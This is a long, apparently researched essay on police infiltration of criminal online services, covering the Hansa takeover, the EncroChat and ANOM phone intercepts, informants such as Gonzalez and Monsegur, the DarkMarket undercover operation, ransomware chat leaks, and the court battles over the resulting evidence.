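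The Americans said nothing, so AlphaBay's users had to guess what had happened. Bradley and Stringhini read what people wrote that week on two Reddit forums about darknet markets. The most popular theory was an exit scam, in which a market's administrators vanish with their customers' money. People recommended Hansa most often as a replacement, and only three comments expressed dislike of it. Its supporters mainly praised its multisignature payments, which they thought would protect them from another exit scam.

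Soon more than 5,000 people a day were registering on Hansa, eight times the usual number. When newspapers reported Cazes's death and the police raid on AlphaBay, so many more came that the Dutch police temporarily suspended new registrations. Dutch law required the officers to record every sale and report it to Europol, and they could no longer keep up.

On 20 July the Americans and the Dutch announced both operations. The police posted a notice on Hansa's site, quoted in Bitcoin Magazine (2017), telling users that the police had modified the source code and captured passwords and order information.

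The Dutch police had gathered at least some data on 420,000 users, including about 10,000 home addresses, which they gave to Europol. The number of sales they watched is less certain. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch police take control of dark web market, monitor thousands of deals* (2017) reports a police figure of more than 50,000, but the officers later told WIRED it was about 27,000. The lower figure is exactly 1,000 a day for 27 days, so it may be an estimate.

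The police made few arrests by comparison. By February 2018 the Dutch police had arrested a dozen of Hansa's top sellers, out of about 3,600 sellers on the site, though police in other countries also made arrests. The Dutch police had also visited about 50 buyers at home to warn them, and had arrested only one buyer, who bought in bulk. DEA (2018) describes similar visits to suspected opioid buyers across the United States, which the agency hoped would produce leads for later searches and arrests. Some people on Reddit had predicted that the police would have more data than they could investigate, and these early figures suggest the prediction was partly right.

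### Where the sellers went

The Dutch also wanted to damage the trust that keeps such markets going. An ordinary closure rarely does that for long. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019) found that when a market closes, whether through a raid or an exit scam, trading volumes fall only temporarily. After police closed Silk Road and its successor, trade across the remaining markets grew.

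Sellers recover quickly because they can take their reputations with them. Each has a PGP key and can sign a message with it on a new site to prove to former customers that they are the same seller. Global Initiative's *An archetypal drug market* describes this happening in June 2025, when a large market called Archetyp went offline. Within hours its sellers were on forums proving who they were, and many were soon moving to other markets.

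After Hansa, however, the police could use a reused name or key to link a seller's new account to their records. Van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, tested whether sellers behaved differently as a result. They collected the names of all 220 sellers who joined the forum of Dream Market, the largest surviving market, between 1 July and 1 September 2017. They looked up each name on Grams, a search engine that matched sellers across markets by user name and PGP key.

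Half of the 220 sellers had come from AlphaBay alone, 8% had sold on both AlphaBay and Hansa, and only 2% had come from Hansa alone. The remaining 40% had no history that Grams could find. Of the 131 with a known history, 66% had kept their name and key, 20% had changed only the key, 8% had changed only the name, and 6% had changed both.

The researchers concluded that many Hansa sellers had started again under new identities, losing their reputations and customers. The timing fits this view, since around 22 July, just after the police announcement, sellers known from Hansa stopped arriving at Dream Market while the number with no history kept rising. A few sellers who tried to start afresh gave themselves away by registering their new key with their old email address, and others may have been more careful. An earlier version of the study, *Examining the Effects of Operation Bayonet on Dream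 Market* by van Wegberg, Verburgh and colleagues, compared a seller who starts afresh to a Michelin-starred restaurant that changes its name, location and phone number.

The evidence is weaker than that comparison suggests. Hansa was much smaller than AlphaBay, so fewer of its sellers would have turned up on Dream Market. If AlphaBay really had 40,000 sellers, only about ten of Hansa's 3,600 would have moved at the same rate, and about four did. The study also doesn't establish how many newcomers Dream Market attracted in a normal month, so some of the 40% may have been new to the trade. It could not count sellers who quit, and it followed Dream Market for only six weeks after Hansa closed.

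The figures also depend on how the researchers classified sellers. In the earlier version, which covered 195 sellers up to the middle of August, 54% of those with a known past had changed nothing. With two more weeks of data, the share rose to 66%, and the number who had changed something fell from about 54 to about 45. Adding new sellers could not have lowered that number, so the researchers must have reclassified some existing ones.

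Buyers and sellers talked as if they had lost trust. Bradley and Stringhini found that after the announcement, Reddit users worried more about their data than about lost money. Many suspected that the police had steered them to Hansa and that the next popular market would also be a trap, so they struggled to agree on where to go. Some wanted markets to drop automatic encryption because it had made buyers careless.

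Few of them meant to stop, though. In about 85% of the comments that stated a choice, the writer planned to keep trading, although often only in small amounts or directly with a seller they already knew. Before anyone knew that police were involved, 9 of 132 comments on the subject, or about 7%, mentioned leaving or taking a break. The announcement therefore seems to have roughly doubled the share of people who planned to stop, but from a very low level. Bradley and Stringhini warn that they could not tell whether the posters really used the markets or were telling the truth.

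Dream Market was gaining about 20 users a day before July, then more than 60. Nicolas Christin, who studies darknet markets at Carnegie Mellon University, told WIRED that the operation had caused "a lot of upheaval" in the short term, but that he didn't know whether it had lasted. Some of the distrust did last, according to a later review of five years of underground trading by the security company Trend Micro. Infosecurity Magazine's *Police Efforts Help to Erode Trust on Dark Web* summarises the review's finding that market users widely feared police surveillance and exit scams. The operation probably made sellers more cautious and trading more awkward without greatly reducing the trade.

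### The objection to police running a drug market

When the Dutch first proposed the takeover in The Hague, Louisa Marion, one of the American prosecutors, wondered whether it was legal or ethical. Australian police had set a troubling precedent in 2014, when they ran a site for sharing child sexual abuse material for six months to identify its users. Critics later argued that the police had committed the crime they were investigating. On Hansa, police officers helped strangers sell tens of thousands of orders, most of them drugs, and worked to keep the customers satisfied. Reddit users called this hypocritical. The objection is stronger for ANOM, an encrypted phone service for criminals that police built themselves.

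The Dutch police replied that they had acted lawfully. IBTimes UK's *Hidden websites seized* (2017) reports that a judicial authority had approved the takeover. NL Times' *Dutch police takes down international dark web market* (2017) reports that police, when asked whether they were allowed to do this, answered that it was an infiltration operation. When someone sold a large quantity of drugs, detectives tried to trace it and informed the authorities in the countries concerned. They also gave more than 500 Dutch delivery addresses to postal and courier companies so the companies could stop the parcels. In August 2017, van Wegberg and colleagues still expected the courts to rule on whether the operation was legal.

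On the ethical question, Ras told WIRED that the sales "would have taken place anyway" on a different market. The growth of Dream Market after Hansa closed supports him. If users will always find another market, closing Hansa at once would have prevented few sales, and the police would have learned far less. But this argument applies only to sales that would have happened elsewhere, and the police may have encouraged additional sales by running the site better than its owners had. It also doesn't settle whether officers should help with a sale that someone else would otherwise have arranged, especially when the drugs might kill the buyer.

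The police banned one product, fentanyl, an opioid so strong that a tiny amount can be fatal. Some Reddit users approved because they thought Hansa would attract less attention from the police. Bradley and Stringhini date the ban to 18 July, two days before the site closed, so the police had apparently let sellers offer fentanyl for most of their time in charge.

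## EncroChat and ANOM: infiltrating encrypted phone networks

The Dutch police took over Hansa by having its two administrators arrested. In spring 2020 French police infiltrated EncroChat, a company that sold encrypted phones, without arresting or recruiting anyone. They reached its server through the hosting company and used EncroChat's update system to install spyware on customers' phones. By then the FBI was already reading messages on ANOM, a rival brand it had built with an informant from the phone trade. Criminals recommended ANOM to one another.

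### EncroChat's phones and its server

EncroChat altered ordinary Android phones and sold them with a subscription. It disconnected the camera, microphone and location receiver, and its messaging app could reach only other EncroChat phones. Users went by made-up names, and their messages disappeared after seven days by default. *The Case of Encrochat* (Albrecht, Park and colleagues, 2024) uses eight French warrants, British and German court cases, press reports and old internet records to reconstruct how police broke in. It quotes a 2021 Liverpool Crown Court ruling that puts the estimated cost of a phone at £2,400 to £3,000 a year.

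In the Liverpool case, prosecutors argued that only serious criminals used the phones. They pointed to the price, the secretive sales network and the lack of complaints from lawful users after the hack. The lack of complaints proves little, because anyone who complained would have had to admit owning a phone that police treated as a sign of guilt.

EncroChat's server relayed encrypted messages that it could not decrypt. It ran on the hosting company OVH's machines in Roubaix, in northern France. In December 2018 a French court let police copy the server's contents, which they did in January and October 2019. Most of the copied disks were encrypted, but EncroChat had left a few important ones unencrypted. With Europol's help, police also recovered a password, "theskeletonkey", which Albrecht and colleagues later guessed in a hundredth of a second.

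The copies held payment records, the phones' identification numbers, and resellers' pseudonyms matched to delivery addresses. They also included backups of customers' encrypted notes. Police cracked 981 of the 7,582 passwords protecting the notes and read 8,725 files, many about drugs. They still needed to get into the phones to read the chat messages.

The French had help from abroad. According to a police document obtained by VICE, Britain's National Crime Agency worked with the Gendarmerie, one of France's national police forces, for more than 18 months to find a weakness in EncroChat. French and Dutch investigators formed a joint team in 2020.

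### The false update

Starting in January 2020, French judges authorized police to put capture software on the server, and later on every device connected to it. Other orders barred OVH and the companies that managed EncroChat's web addresses from interfering. OVH also had to redirect the phones' update requests to police machines. At 5:15 pm on 1 April, police loaded their software onto the update servers.

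The Court of Appeal's *A, B, D & C v Regina* (2021) sets out an English judge's findings on what happened next, which he made after fifteen days of argument and evidence. The software first copied everything still stored on the phone, typically a week of messages, and then collected new messages as people wrote and received them. The copies went to the Gendarmerie's digital crime unit and from there to Europol. The software took each message from the sender's phone before encryption or from the recipient's phone after decryption, so police did not need to break the encryption.

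For years nobody outside the operation could explain why the phones had accepted the software. Android installs an app update only if it carries the same digital signature as the installed version, and in 2024 Albrecht and colleagues still could not tell whether police had obtained EncroChat's signing key. In August 2026 the magazine Computer Weekly reported that French intelligence had used a known Android flaw that makers of commercial spyware had exploited before. This Week in Security's *august 23 2026 edition* (2026) summarises the report.

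*A Real-World Law-Enforcement Hack* (Albrecht, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes EncroChat as vertically integrated, meaning that it supplied the phones, wrote the apps and ran the service. Customers chose this arrangement so that they would not have to trust anyone else. The attack was worth the effort because the same arrangement let police reach all of them through one company's updates.

In May users complained that they could no longer wipe their phones remotely. EncroChat's staff found the spying software and sent out a fix, but the software was back almost at once. They then alerted KPN, the company that supplied their SIM cards, which blocked connections to the attacking servers. On 12 June EncroChat warned its customers that governments had seized its web addresses, and told them to switch off their phones and physically dispose of them. It said the attack had lasted about 30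 minutes, but police had been collecting messages for ten weeks.

### Thousands of arrests

Police had begun acting on the messages before the warning went out, and the arrests continued for years. Silicon UK's *EncroChat Shutdown Results In Thousands Of Arrests* reports that the first results announced in 2020 included 746 arrests, two tonnes of drugs and £54 million in cash. French and Dutch officials presented the most recent worldwide totals in Lille on 27 June 2023. Eurojust's *Dismantling encrypted criminal EncroChat communications leads to over 6 500 arrests* (2023) gives 6,558 arrests, including 197 of "high value targets". The Independent's *A 3-year probe of encrypted phones led to the seizure of hundreds* reports that investigators had also seized more than 100 tonnes of cocaine, 160 tonnes of cannabis, 3 tonnes of heroin and nearly €740 million in cash. They had frozen another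 €154 million in assets and bank accounts, and courts had imposed 7,134 years of imprisonment.

These totals are hard to check. The Record's *More than 6,500 arrested since French and Dutch police's EncroChat hack* notes that the officials did not identify the authorities whose figures they added up. The number of users is also uncertain. Prosecutors in Lille spoke of about 60,000, while Partouche and Berthélémy (2024), a defence lawyer and a digital rights campaigner, count 32,000 whose messages police collected. Even if everyone arrested had owned a phone, police had arrested between about a tenth and a fifth of the users.

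Police read EncroChat's messages through a technical intrusion that did not need an informant and that the company's own staff fought. The case fits poorly with the idea that hidden operations fall because an insider talks or slips up. OVH was a human intermediary of a kind, but it was an ordinary business under a court order, with no criminal secrets to trade.

The gains, however, came from arresting people. EncroChat's users lost their drugs, cash and freedom because detectives read their messages, identified them and tracked them down. The users had made this easier by trusting the phones. Motherboard saw documents in which they openly discussed price lists, large drug deals and customers' names. Switching off the server alone would have left users needing new phones, but it would not have given police the messages that led to these arrests and seizures.

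### How the FBI got criminals to sell its phones

ANOM followed an American investigation into another supplier of encrypted phones to criminals. Motherboard has reported that in 2018 a former seller of such phones became an informant and gave the FBI a new product. The informant already had a place in the trade and knew people who sold phones to organised criminals, which an undercover agent would have needed years to achieve. The FBI developed the product with the Australian Federal Police and marketed it through front companies.

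ANOM messages had end-to-end encryption, but the app also sent an encrypted copy of each one to a server that the FBI called iBot. *How the FBI and AFP accessed encrypted messages in TrojanShield investigation* includes the bureau's description of the system. For phones outside the United States, the server decrypted the copy with the informant's code and immediately re-encrypted it with the FBI's. It then forwarded the copy to a second server, where the FBI could read it. Users could change their screen names as often as they liked, but each user had a fixed identifier, and the FBI kept a list of the names linked to it.

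The first server had to be outside the United States because of the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. From summer 2019 it was in a European Union country whose name the FBI has promised to keep secret. A court there approved the copying in October 2019, and the country passed the messages to the Americans under a treaty until June 2021. German judges accepted this account of the facts. *What Remains of the ordre public in Transnational Surveillance?*, a legal commentary on their rulings, sets it out in detail.

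Drug traffickers cannot easily check what a phone does with their messages, so they have to trust the seller. Distributors who knew their customers personally and were unaware of the FBI's involvement could vouch for ANOM more convincingly than any advertisement. Satisfied buyers then recommended it to others. Netherlands Police's *Police again succeed in large-scale interception of criminal messages* describes criminals praising ANOM to one another for its "absolute reliability".

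By October 2019 ANOM had several hundred users. In March 2021 police took down a larger competitor, Sky ECC, and many of its customers looked for a replacement. That same month an anonymous blogger called ANOM a scam, but sales rose sharply. By May 2021 there were 11,800 phones, about 9,000 of them in use, according to *Operation Trojan Shield*, which is named after the FBI operation.

Police ended the operation in June 2021 with raids in many of the 16 participating countries. They had collected 27 million messages in 45 languages, about drugs, weapons, robberies and contract killings, and they made hundreds of arrests. In the Netherlands, they arrested 49 suspects, raided 25 places where people made or stored drugs, and seized €2.3 million. The FBI had reached far fewer people than the French, but it had read their messages for about twenty months without anyone at the company trying to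 stop it.

The objection to Hansa applies more strongly to ANOM. The Dutch police kept an existing market open for less than a month, whereas the FBI and its partners launched a new service that criminals used for nearly two years to plan crimes. Officers who read a plan to kill someone had to choose between protecting the victim and keeping the operation secret, because a warning could reveal that somebody was reading the messages. The Dutch police answer that the messages enabled them to prevent serious crimes. They could also argue that the customers would otherwise have bought a different encrypted phone, as the rush of customers from Sky ECC suggests. This argument is stronger for the phones than for drug sales on Hansa, because a phone harms nobody by itself and other brands were beyond police reach.

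### The people who sold the phones

ANOM's distributors unknowingly helped the FBI by selling phones it could read, and then became defendants. American prosecutors had one distributor, a man named Ayub, extradited to the United States. According to court records reported by Motherboard, the evidence against him included about 3,500 of his communications on ANOM and recordings of his conversations with an FBI informant.

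Computer Weekly reports that in April 2021 Thomas Herdman, a distributor for Sky ECC, agreed to a "proffer session", a meeting in which a suspect tells prosecutors what he knows in the hope of a deal. American prosecutors asked him to travel from France, where he lived, to Madrid for a series of these meetings. A French judge signed a warrant for his arrest on 31 May, Spanish police arrested him three days later, and Spain sent him to Paris. He was still in custody in August 2024, when a French prosecutor recommended releasing him on bail of €5 million. Others in the trade who are considering becoming informants may conclude that a promise from one country gives little protection in another.

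More recent operations have followed the French method. In 2024 police hacked Matrix, an invitation-only service that charged €1,300 to €1,600 for a phone and six months' use. They read its messages live for three months, collecting 2.3 million from at least 8,000 users, according to SecurityWeek. In the same year the Australian Federal Police announced that they had got into another service, Ghost, by altering the updates its administrator sent out, and had arrested him in Sydney. Hacking an existing network is quicker than building one, and its customers already trust it. But it depends on finding a flaw, whereas the FBI designed ANOM so that it could read the messages from the start.

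### The evidence in court

Defendants across Europe have tried to get the messages excluded as evidence. In Britain the argument was about a law that bans most evidence from intercepted communications in order to keep phone-tapping methods secret. The ban does not cover messages that police take from storage under the right kind of warrant. Lawyers for four defendants therefore argued that the French software had caught messages in transmission.

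The Court of Appeal rejected this in February 2021. It reasoned that the software had copied messages held in the phones' memory, either before they left the sender's phone or after they reached the recipient's. Copies taken from a recipient's phone showed the nickname that the recipient had given the sender, which existed only on that phone, so those messages must already have arrived. A second appeal failed in October 2021 after more expert evidence, and the Court of Appeal treated the main questions as settled in *R v Murray and Others* (2023).

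The French state had classified the technique, so defendants could not examine how police had obtained the messages or whether the copies were complete. They objected, and *EncroChat* (Lassalle and Lannier, 2026) traces the rulings that followed. In April 2022 the Constitutional Council accepted the secrecy, partly because the law required a technical official to certify any decrypted material. The following year France's highest criminal court decided that this case needed no certificate, since police had taken the messages in readable form and decrypted nothing. The decision removed that safeguard because of the same fact that made the evidence admissible in England.

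In January 2025 the French court also held that the operation was not mass surveillance, because it had targeted all of EncroChat's users but no one else. Two months later the court confirmed that defendants may challenge the hack without first admitting they had an EncroChat phone.

In Germany, the Federal Court of Justice allowed the evidence in March 2022. A Berlin court disagreed and referred questions to the EU Court of Justice, which answered in April 2024. The EU court ruled that a German prosecutor could request the messages without a judge's approval because the French already had them. German courts could not insist that the French should have met German conditions for hacking a phone. But the EU court treated the operation as an interception, so France had to notify every member state where it had tapped users. It also said national courts could exclude messages on which a defendant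 had no effective chance to comment. Computer Weekly's *German court finds hacked EncroChat phone evidence inadmissible* reports that a German court later excluded EncroChat evidence, partly because prosecutors had not sought judicial approval and no German court would have authorised the hack.

Courts outside France have generally left it to French courts to decide whether the hack was legal, so it matters whether a foreign defendant can get a hearing in France. In September 2024 the European Court of Human Rights dismissed a complaint against France from two people whom Britain was prosecuting, ruling that they should have gone to the French courts first. Lassalle and Lannier doubt that foreigners could have known about this option, or that a French court would have heard someone with no case in France.

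The same dispute has since arisen over Sky ECC. In September 2025 France's highest criminal court asked the EU Court of Justice whether it must hear suspects who are being prosecuted in other member states. Before the EU court answered, a court in Catanzaro, Italy, excluded all the Sky ECC chats in a 2026 case because the defendants could not challenge the collection and transfer of the messages in either country, according to *SkyECC Evidence Excluded in Italy* (2026), an account by Joint Defense Team, a group of defence lawyers. Crimesite's *Advocaat-generaal EU-hof* (2026) reports that the EU court's Advocate General, whose opinions do not bind the judges, has sided with the suspects. The EU court had not ruled by early December 2026.

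People convicted through ANOM have an even harder time challenging the evidence, because they do not know which country's courts to approach. Germany's Federal Court of Justice nevertheless admitted the messages in January 2025, and the Federal Constitutional Court agreed that September. Both courts presumed that the unnamed country had acted lawfully, since nothing showed otherwise. The Constitutional Court added that defendants could still dispute at trial whether the messages were genuine. This gives defendants little protection, because the chats are often the only evidence and the US Department of Justice has told Germany that the FBI will not provide witnesses or authenticate documents.

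## Shadowcrew, DarkMarket and LulzSec: informants and undercover insiders

ANOM began with an informant from the phone trade, and Silk Road investigators used access that Curtis Green and another staff member handed over after agents came to their homes. American agencies have recruited members of online crime groups since at least 2003. Two of the best-known recruits are Albert Gonzalez, a moderator on the stolen-card site Shadowcrew, and Hector Monsegur, a founder of the hacking group LulzSec. On DarkMarket, another card site, the FBI used an undercover agent. The three operations led to about 90 arrests. But Gonzalez stole tens of millions of card numbers while the government was paying him, and Monsegur helped start a destructive attack while the FBI was watching him.

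### From arrest to cooperation

In July 2003 a New York detective looking for car thieves followed Gonzalez into a bank lobby and watched him withdraw cash with one card after another. Gonzalez had copied stolen card numbers onto blank cards. *The hacker who went into the cold* (2010), an abridged magazine profile by James Verini in The EastAfrican, reports that New Jersey investigators, who had made little progress on this kind of fraud, questioned him and found data on millions of card accounts on his home computer. He was also good at explaining how the trade worked. After a couple of interviews he agreed to help in order to avoid prosecution. "I was 22 years old and scared," he told Verini.

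The FBI went to Monsegur's home in New York on 7 June 2011. It knew who he was but had not identified the other five core members of LulzSec. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York wrote in *Government's Notice of Intent to Move Pursuant to Section 5K1.1(a)(1)-(5)* (2014) that he admitted his crimes, agreed at once to cooperate and went through his computer files with agents that night. Within hours he was back online, working for the FBI. He had to return quickly because LulzSec planned to destroy its evidence and disband if police arrested a member or anyone stayed out of touch too long.

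In August 2011 Monsegur pleaded guilty to twelve counts. He faced more than 124 years in prison, according to Courthouse News, and the government agreed not to prosecute him for most of the other crimes he had admitted, including selling marijuana and possessing a handgun. The sentencing guidelines recommended 259 to 317 months, or about 22 to 26 years. That range was higher because he had admitted belonging to the groups behind other attacks, so the calculation used a loss of $20 million to $50 million instead of the $1 million to $2.5 million in damage he had personally caused.

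American prosecutors can ask a judge to sentence a defendant who has given substantial help below the guidelines and below any mandatory minimum. The judge considers how extensive, useful, truthful and prompt the help was, and what danger it brought. Prosecutors made the request for Monsegur only days before his sentencing in May 2014, so for three years he had a strong reason to keep them satisfied.

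Monsegur was also looking after two girls as a foster parent, and The New Inquiry's *It was because of his kids* quotes someone involved in catching him as saying that he didn't want to go to prison and leave them: "That's how we got him". He handed over his old laptop and his encryption keys and worked almost daily from FBI offices, then from home on a laptop the bureau supplied. The Daily Dot's *How an FBI informant orchestrated the Stratfor hack* reports that the FBI logged everything he typed and put a camera in his house.

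Police tolerate informants' criminal pasts because of the people they know. DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Compliance* distinguishes informants, who may be involved in crime themselves, from people who come across information in their ordinary work. An informant has to keep associating with criminals to stay useful, which also gives him the chance to commit more crimes.

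### What Gonzalez supplied and what he stole

Shadowcrew's members traded stolen card numbers, forged documents and advice on fraud. Gonzalez used his position as a moderator to persuade them to use a virtual private network, a service that encrypts traffic between computers, which the Secret Service tapped under a court order. Undercover buyers joined the site and traced its users, and the agency eventually moved the whole site onto a server of its own.

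On 26 October 2004 Gonzalez sat in the Secret Service's headquarters in Washington and drew the main targets into an online chat. Agents began knocking on doors at nine that evening, and by midnight they had arrested 28 people in eight American states and six other countries, most of them a few feet from their computers. "When someone trusts you, they let their guard down," Gonzalez said later. Prosecutors eventually indicted 19 people. The suspects had dealt in at least 1.7 million stolen card numbers, according to the U.S. Secret Service (2004), which put the actual losses at more than $4.3 million.

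He moved back to Miami for his safety, and by late 2004 he was exploring the weak wireless networks of large shops. His associates sat in car parks with laptops and radio antennas, broke into the shops' networks and reached the computers that stored card payments. One chain led them to its parent company, TJX. By the end of 2006 the gang had information linked to more than 40 million cards.

The Secret Service had begun paying Gonzalez as an informant in early 2006, at $75,000 a year according to The Register, and invited him to speak at seminars. "It seemed he was trying to do the right thing," the agent who knew him best told Verini. The U.S. Secret Service (2009) later acknowledged that its own informant had been the mastermind of the TJX thefts. Those thefts involved more than twenty times as many card numbers as the Shadowcrew case he had helped to build. Associated Press' *Ex-informant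 charged with even bigger data theft this time* reports that he had also been passing information about investigations to criminals, and that prosecutors charged him over another 130 million accounts.

Gonzalez told Verini that the agency's pay "wasn't enough" and that he couldn't stop once he had started. He also said his loyalty had always been to other hackers. Computerworld New Zealand's *TJX hacker sentenced to consecutive 20-year terms* quotes prosecutors as saying he committed the thefts while on pretrial release, so his earlier case was still pending. By then he evidently feared prison less than he had on the night of his arrest, and his salary was small compared with what he could steal. His handlers could judge the work he did for them, but they missed the thefts he was committing the rest of the time.

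In March 2010 two judges sentenced Albert Gonzalez to concurrent terms of 20 years and 20 years and a day, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader of Hacking Ring Sentenced for Massive Identity Thefts* (2010). He later tried to withdraw his guilty plea, claiming that the Secret Service had authorised his crimes. The Justice Department denied this, according to American Banker's *TJX Hacker Not Authorized By Secret Service, Says Justice*. The claim is hard to believe, because the agency had nothing to gain from the theft of 40 million card numbers.

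### Keith Mularski and DarkMarket

Keith Mularski, an FBI agent, spent about three years posing as a Polish criminal called Master Splyntr, a name he took from a cartoon rat. Computerworld New Zealand's *Three years undercover with the identity thieves* explains how he kept up the act. He created the character around July 2005. He had learned spammers' methods on an earlier FBI project, so he could "talk shop" without sending any spam. He also avoided asking for details if someone offered him a new way of attacking computers.

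Mularski befriended the man who ran DarkMarket and offered to host the site. According to KUNC's *The FBI agent who became a black market mogul* (2011), the man accepted one night in October 2006, saying "Let's move it, bro". The FBI now had the site on its own machines without having to arrest or threaten anyone.

The FBI reportedly controlled DarkMarket for about two years, compared with the 27 days that Dutch police ran Hansa. iTnews' *FBI sting busts 56 for buying, selling stolen credit card data* reports that the operation led to 56 arrests and prevented an estimated $70 million in losses. DarkMarket had 2,500 registered members at its height, or roughly 45 for every arrest, although some may have been inactive or registered twice. A German radio station revealed the operation in 2008.

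Unlike an informant such as Gonzalez, an undercover agent has no criminal friends to protect, and his supervisors can dismiss him. But Mularski had to spend years in his role, and the two agents who robbed and extorted Silk Road showed that officers can also give in to temptation.

Undercover officers can also collect evidence without getting a job inside. Kingdom Market, a darknet market, sold drugs and stolen identity documents from March 2021 to December 2023. Investigators began working undercover on it around July 2022, according to *Slovakian man admits aiding darknet market that sold drugs* (2026), a notice from the US Social Security Administration's Office of the Inspector General. They bought fentanyl, methamphetamine and an American passport. A Slovakian man named Bill admitted that he helped run the site, received cryptocurrency from a wallet linked to it and had access to accounts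 that posted on its behalf.

At a day-long hearing in May 2026 Bill tried to play down his role, but the judge found that he had been a leader or organiser and sentenced him to 200 months. SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Slovakian administrator of darknet market that sold drugs and stolen personal information* (2026) reports that the market's servers showed more than 1,500 heroin sales. A few purchases can prove what a market sells, but they reveal little about who runs it. Prosecutors could point to Bill's accounts and payments as evidence of his role.

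### What Monsegur supplied

In 2011, LulzSec broke into the computers of companies and governments, including Sony, the broadcaster PBS and the US Senate, and published what it stole. Its six core members divided the work. Monsegur, known as Sabu, looked for weaknesses in code, while others tricked people into revealing passwords, organised the attacks, handled publicity or supplied servers.

The FBI needed to connect nicknames to people. At its direction, Monsegur asked other hackers for proof of attacks they boasted about, such as logs, and police later found the same files on the hackers' computers. He also asked harmless-sounding questions whose answers, combined with other evidence, showed where someone lived. Monsegur chatted from New York with Jeremy Hammond, a hacker in Chicago whom prosecutors called the FBI's top cybercrime target, while one team watched Hammond's home and another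 monitored his connection from Washington. Agents arrested Hammond on 5 March 2012 while he was chatting with Monsegur. Hammond's laptop was still logged in to a security company's network.

In their 2014 memorandum, prosecutors credited Monsegur with helping to identify and convict eight people, though one of them, Matthew Keys, was still awaiting trial. The others' sentences ranged from probation to ten years for Hammond. The eight did not include AVUnit, the core member who supplied LulzSec's servers, so even an informant working around the clock at the centre of a six-person group did not lead prosecutors to every member.

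The FBI also warned hackers' targets, using what the hackers had told Monsegur. By its own estimate, it prevented or disrupted at least 300 attacks and secured an American city's water utility. Some warnings came after a break-in and only limited the damage.

Monsegur broke the terms of his release once, by posting online without permission, and spent about seven months in custody in 2012. At his sentencing on 27 May 2014, the judge called his cooperation "truly extraordinary" and gave him time served and a year of supervision, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Leading Member Of The International Cybercriminal Group “Lulzsec” Sentenced* (2014).

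### Attacks while the FBI was watching

Sixteen days after Monsegur agreed to cooperate, LulzSec published documents that Hammond had stolen from the Arizona state police, along with officers' home addresses and phone numbers. When the FBI learned of the theft, it immediately warned the department, but it could not stop the release. A retired officer and his wife received hundreds of harassing calls.

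Monsegur, the informant, took an active part in the attack on Stratfor, a private intelligence firm in Texas. On 4 December 2011 a hacker called Hyrriiya told him that he had broken into the company. The Daily Dot and Motherboard obtained sealed chat logs in which Monsegur replied, "That's perfect for #antisec", referring to AntiSec, LulzSec's successor. The next day Monsegur told Hammond about the target, sent him stolen card details that Hammond had not asked for, and later invited Hyrriiya into the group's private chatroom. By 14 December Hammond controlled the company's network. On 24 December he defaced Stratfor's website and wiped its servers. Hammond's associates charged at least $700,000 to customers' cards, and an internal company memo put the total cost at about $3.78 million.

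In *Government's Memorandum of Law with Respect to Sentencing* (2013), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York accepts that Hammond heard of Stratfor from the informant, but argues that Hyrriiya had only limited access and that Hammond did the real work of breaking in. The FBI had Monsegur provide a server on which the hackers stored the stolen data. The server allowed the bureau to alert card companies and gave it evidence against Hammond, whose hard drive held a key to it. In early December, the bureau also told Stratfor about the break-in but, according to the firm's chairman, urged it not to tell its customers.

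The Daily Dot concludes that Monsegur "instigated and orchestrated" the attack. The logs show that he brought the hackers together, but Hammond led the destruction. It is unclear whether the FBI told Monsegur to make the introduction. Even if it did not, it was recording what he typed, and the hackers did not wipe the servers until nineteen days after the introduction. Agents may not have been able to arrest Hammond sooner, since prosecutors say he was identified in March 2012. The agents could have told Monsegur not to share the target, although Hyrriiya might then have found another partner.

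The FBI's role in attacks abroad is also disputed. Motherboard's *How an FBI Informant Helped Anonymous Hack Brazil* reports that Monsegur passed targets, and ways of attacking them, to hackers who disrupted government and company servers in Brazil and other countries. Hammond claimed that the government had used him to attack foreign websites, which prosecutors called "baseless". But they also said that the FBI waited until after Hammond's arrest to tell foreign governments about the weaknesses, when it no longer had to hide Monsegur's role. By the government's own account, then, the FBI left some foreign websites exposed to protect its informant.

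### Insiders who acted on their own

Some insiders expose a group without any police pressure. In February 2022 Conti, a ransomware group that locked victims' files and demanded payment, declared its support for Russia during the invasion of Ukraine. An insider responded by publishing 60,000 of the group's internal messages, according to CPO Magazine's *Insider Leaks Black Basta Ransomware Gang’s Chat Logs Containing Various Details*. Conti stopped using its name within months, but some of its people kept working in ransomware. *Black Basta exposed* (Dissent, 2025) quotes the security company Intel 471, which found that some members of another ransomware group, Black Basta, appeared to have worked with Conti.

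On 11 February 2025, someone calling himself ExploitWhispers leaked about 197,000 Black Basta messages covering a year of the group's work. He said the group had crossed a line by attacking Russian banks, according to SecurityWeek's *Black Basta Leak Offers Glimpse Into Group’s Inner Workings*. He also named the man he said was its leader. TechSpot's *Black Basta ransomware group secrets exposed* cautions that he may have been an outsider who had gained access to the chats.

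Black Basta was already declining when its chat logs leaked. Security Affairs' *Leaked Black Basta chat logs reveal internal conflicts* reports that key members had left for other groups earlier that year, amid quarrels over a leader known as Tramp. Some operators had also been taking ransoms without giving victims a working way to recover their files, which would have made later victims less willing to pay. After the leak, Intel 471 still considered the group active, but at reduced capacity.

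Police can threaten someone with prison, pay them or use their attachment to their family, but they have little control over grievances like these. A leaker chooses what to publish and when, and police cannot easily send them back to ask another question. The group learns of a leak as soon as everyone else does and can change its accounts and passwords, whereas Monsegur's old friends went on confiding in him for nine months.

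### Suspicion and recruitment

The damage that fear of informers does to criminal forums is hard to measure, because people who stay away out of fear leave no trace there. Reddit users grew warier after the Hansa takeover, but few planned to stop trading. KUNC reports that the DarkMarket operation split the card-theft underground into smaller groups but did not end the trade.

A group that fears informers can admit fewer newcomers, but then it has fewer skilled people to choose from. Vetting newcomers also doesn't protect it from an old member who has changed sides. AntiSec let Hyrriiya into its private chatroom within two days of his offer, and he was a real hacker, but Monsegur, the founder who had invited him, was an informant. LulzSec's plan to disband if someone disappeared failed for a similar reason, since Monsegur was gone only briefly. Parmy Olson, who wrote a book about the group,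 told The Daily Dot that Monsegur's eagerness to recruit people for AntiSec had raised questions about a police trap. Hammond and others still kept working with him.

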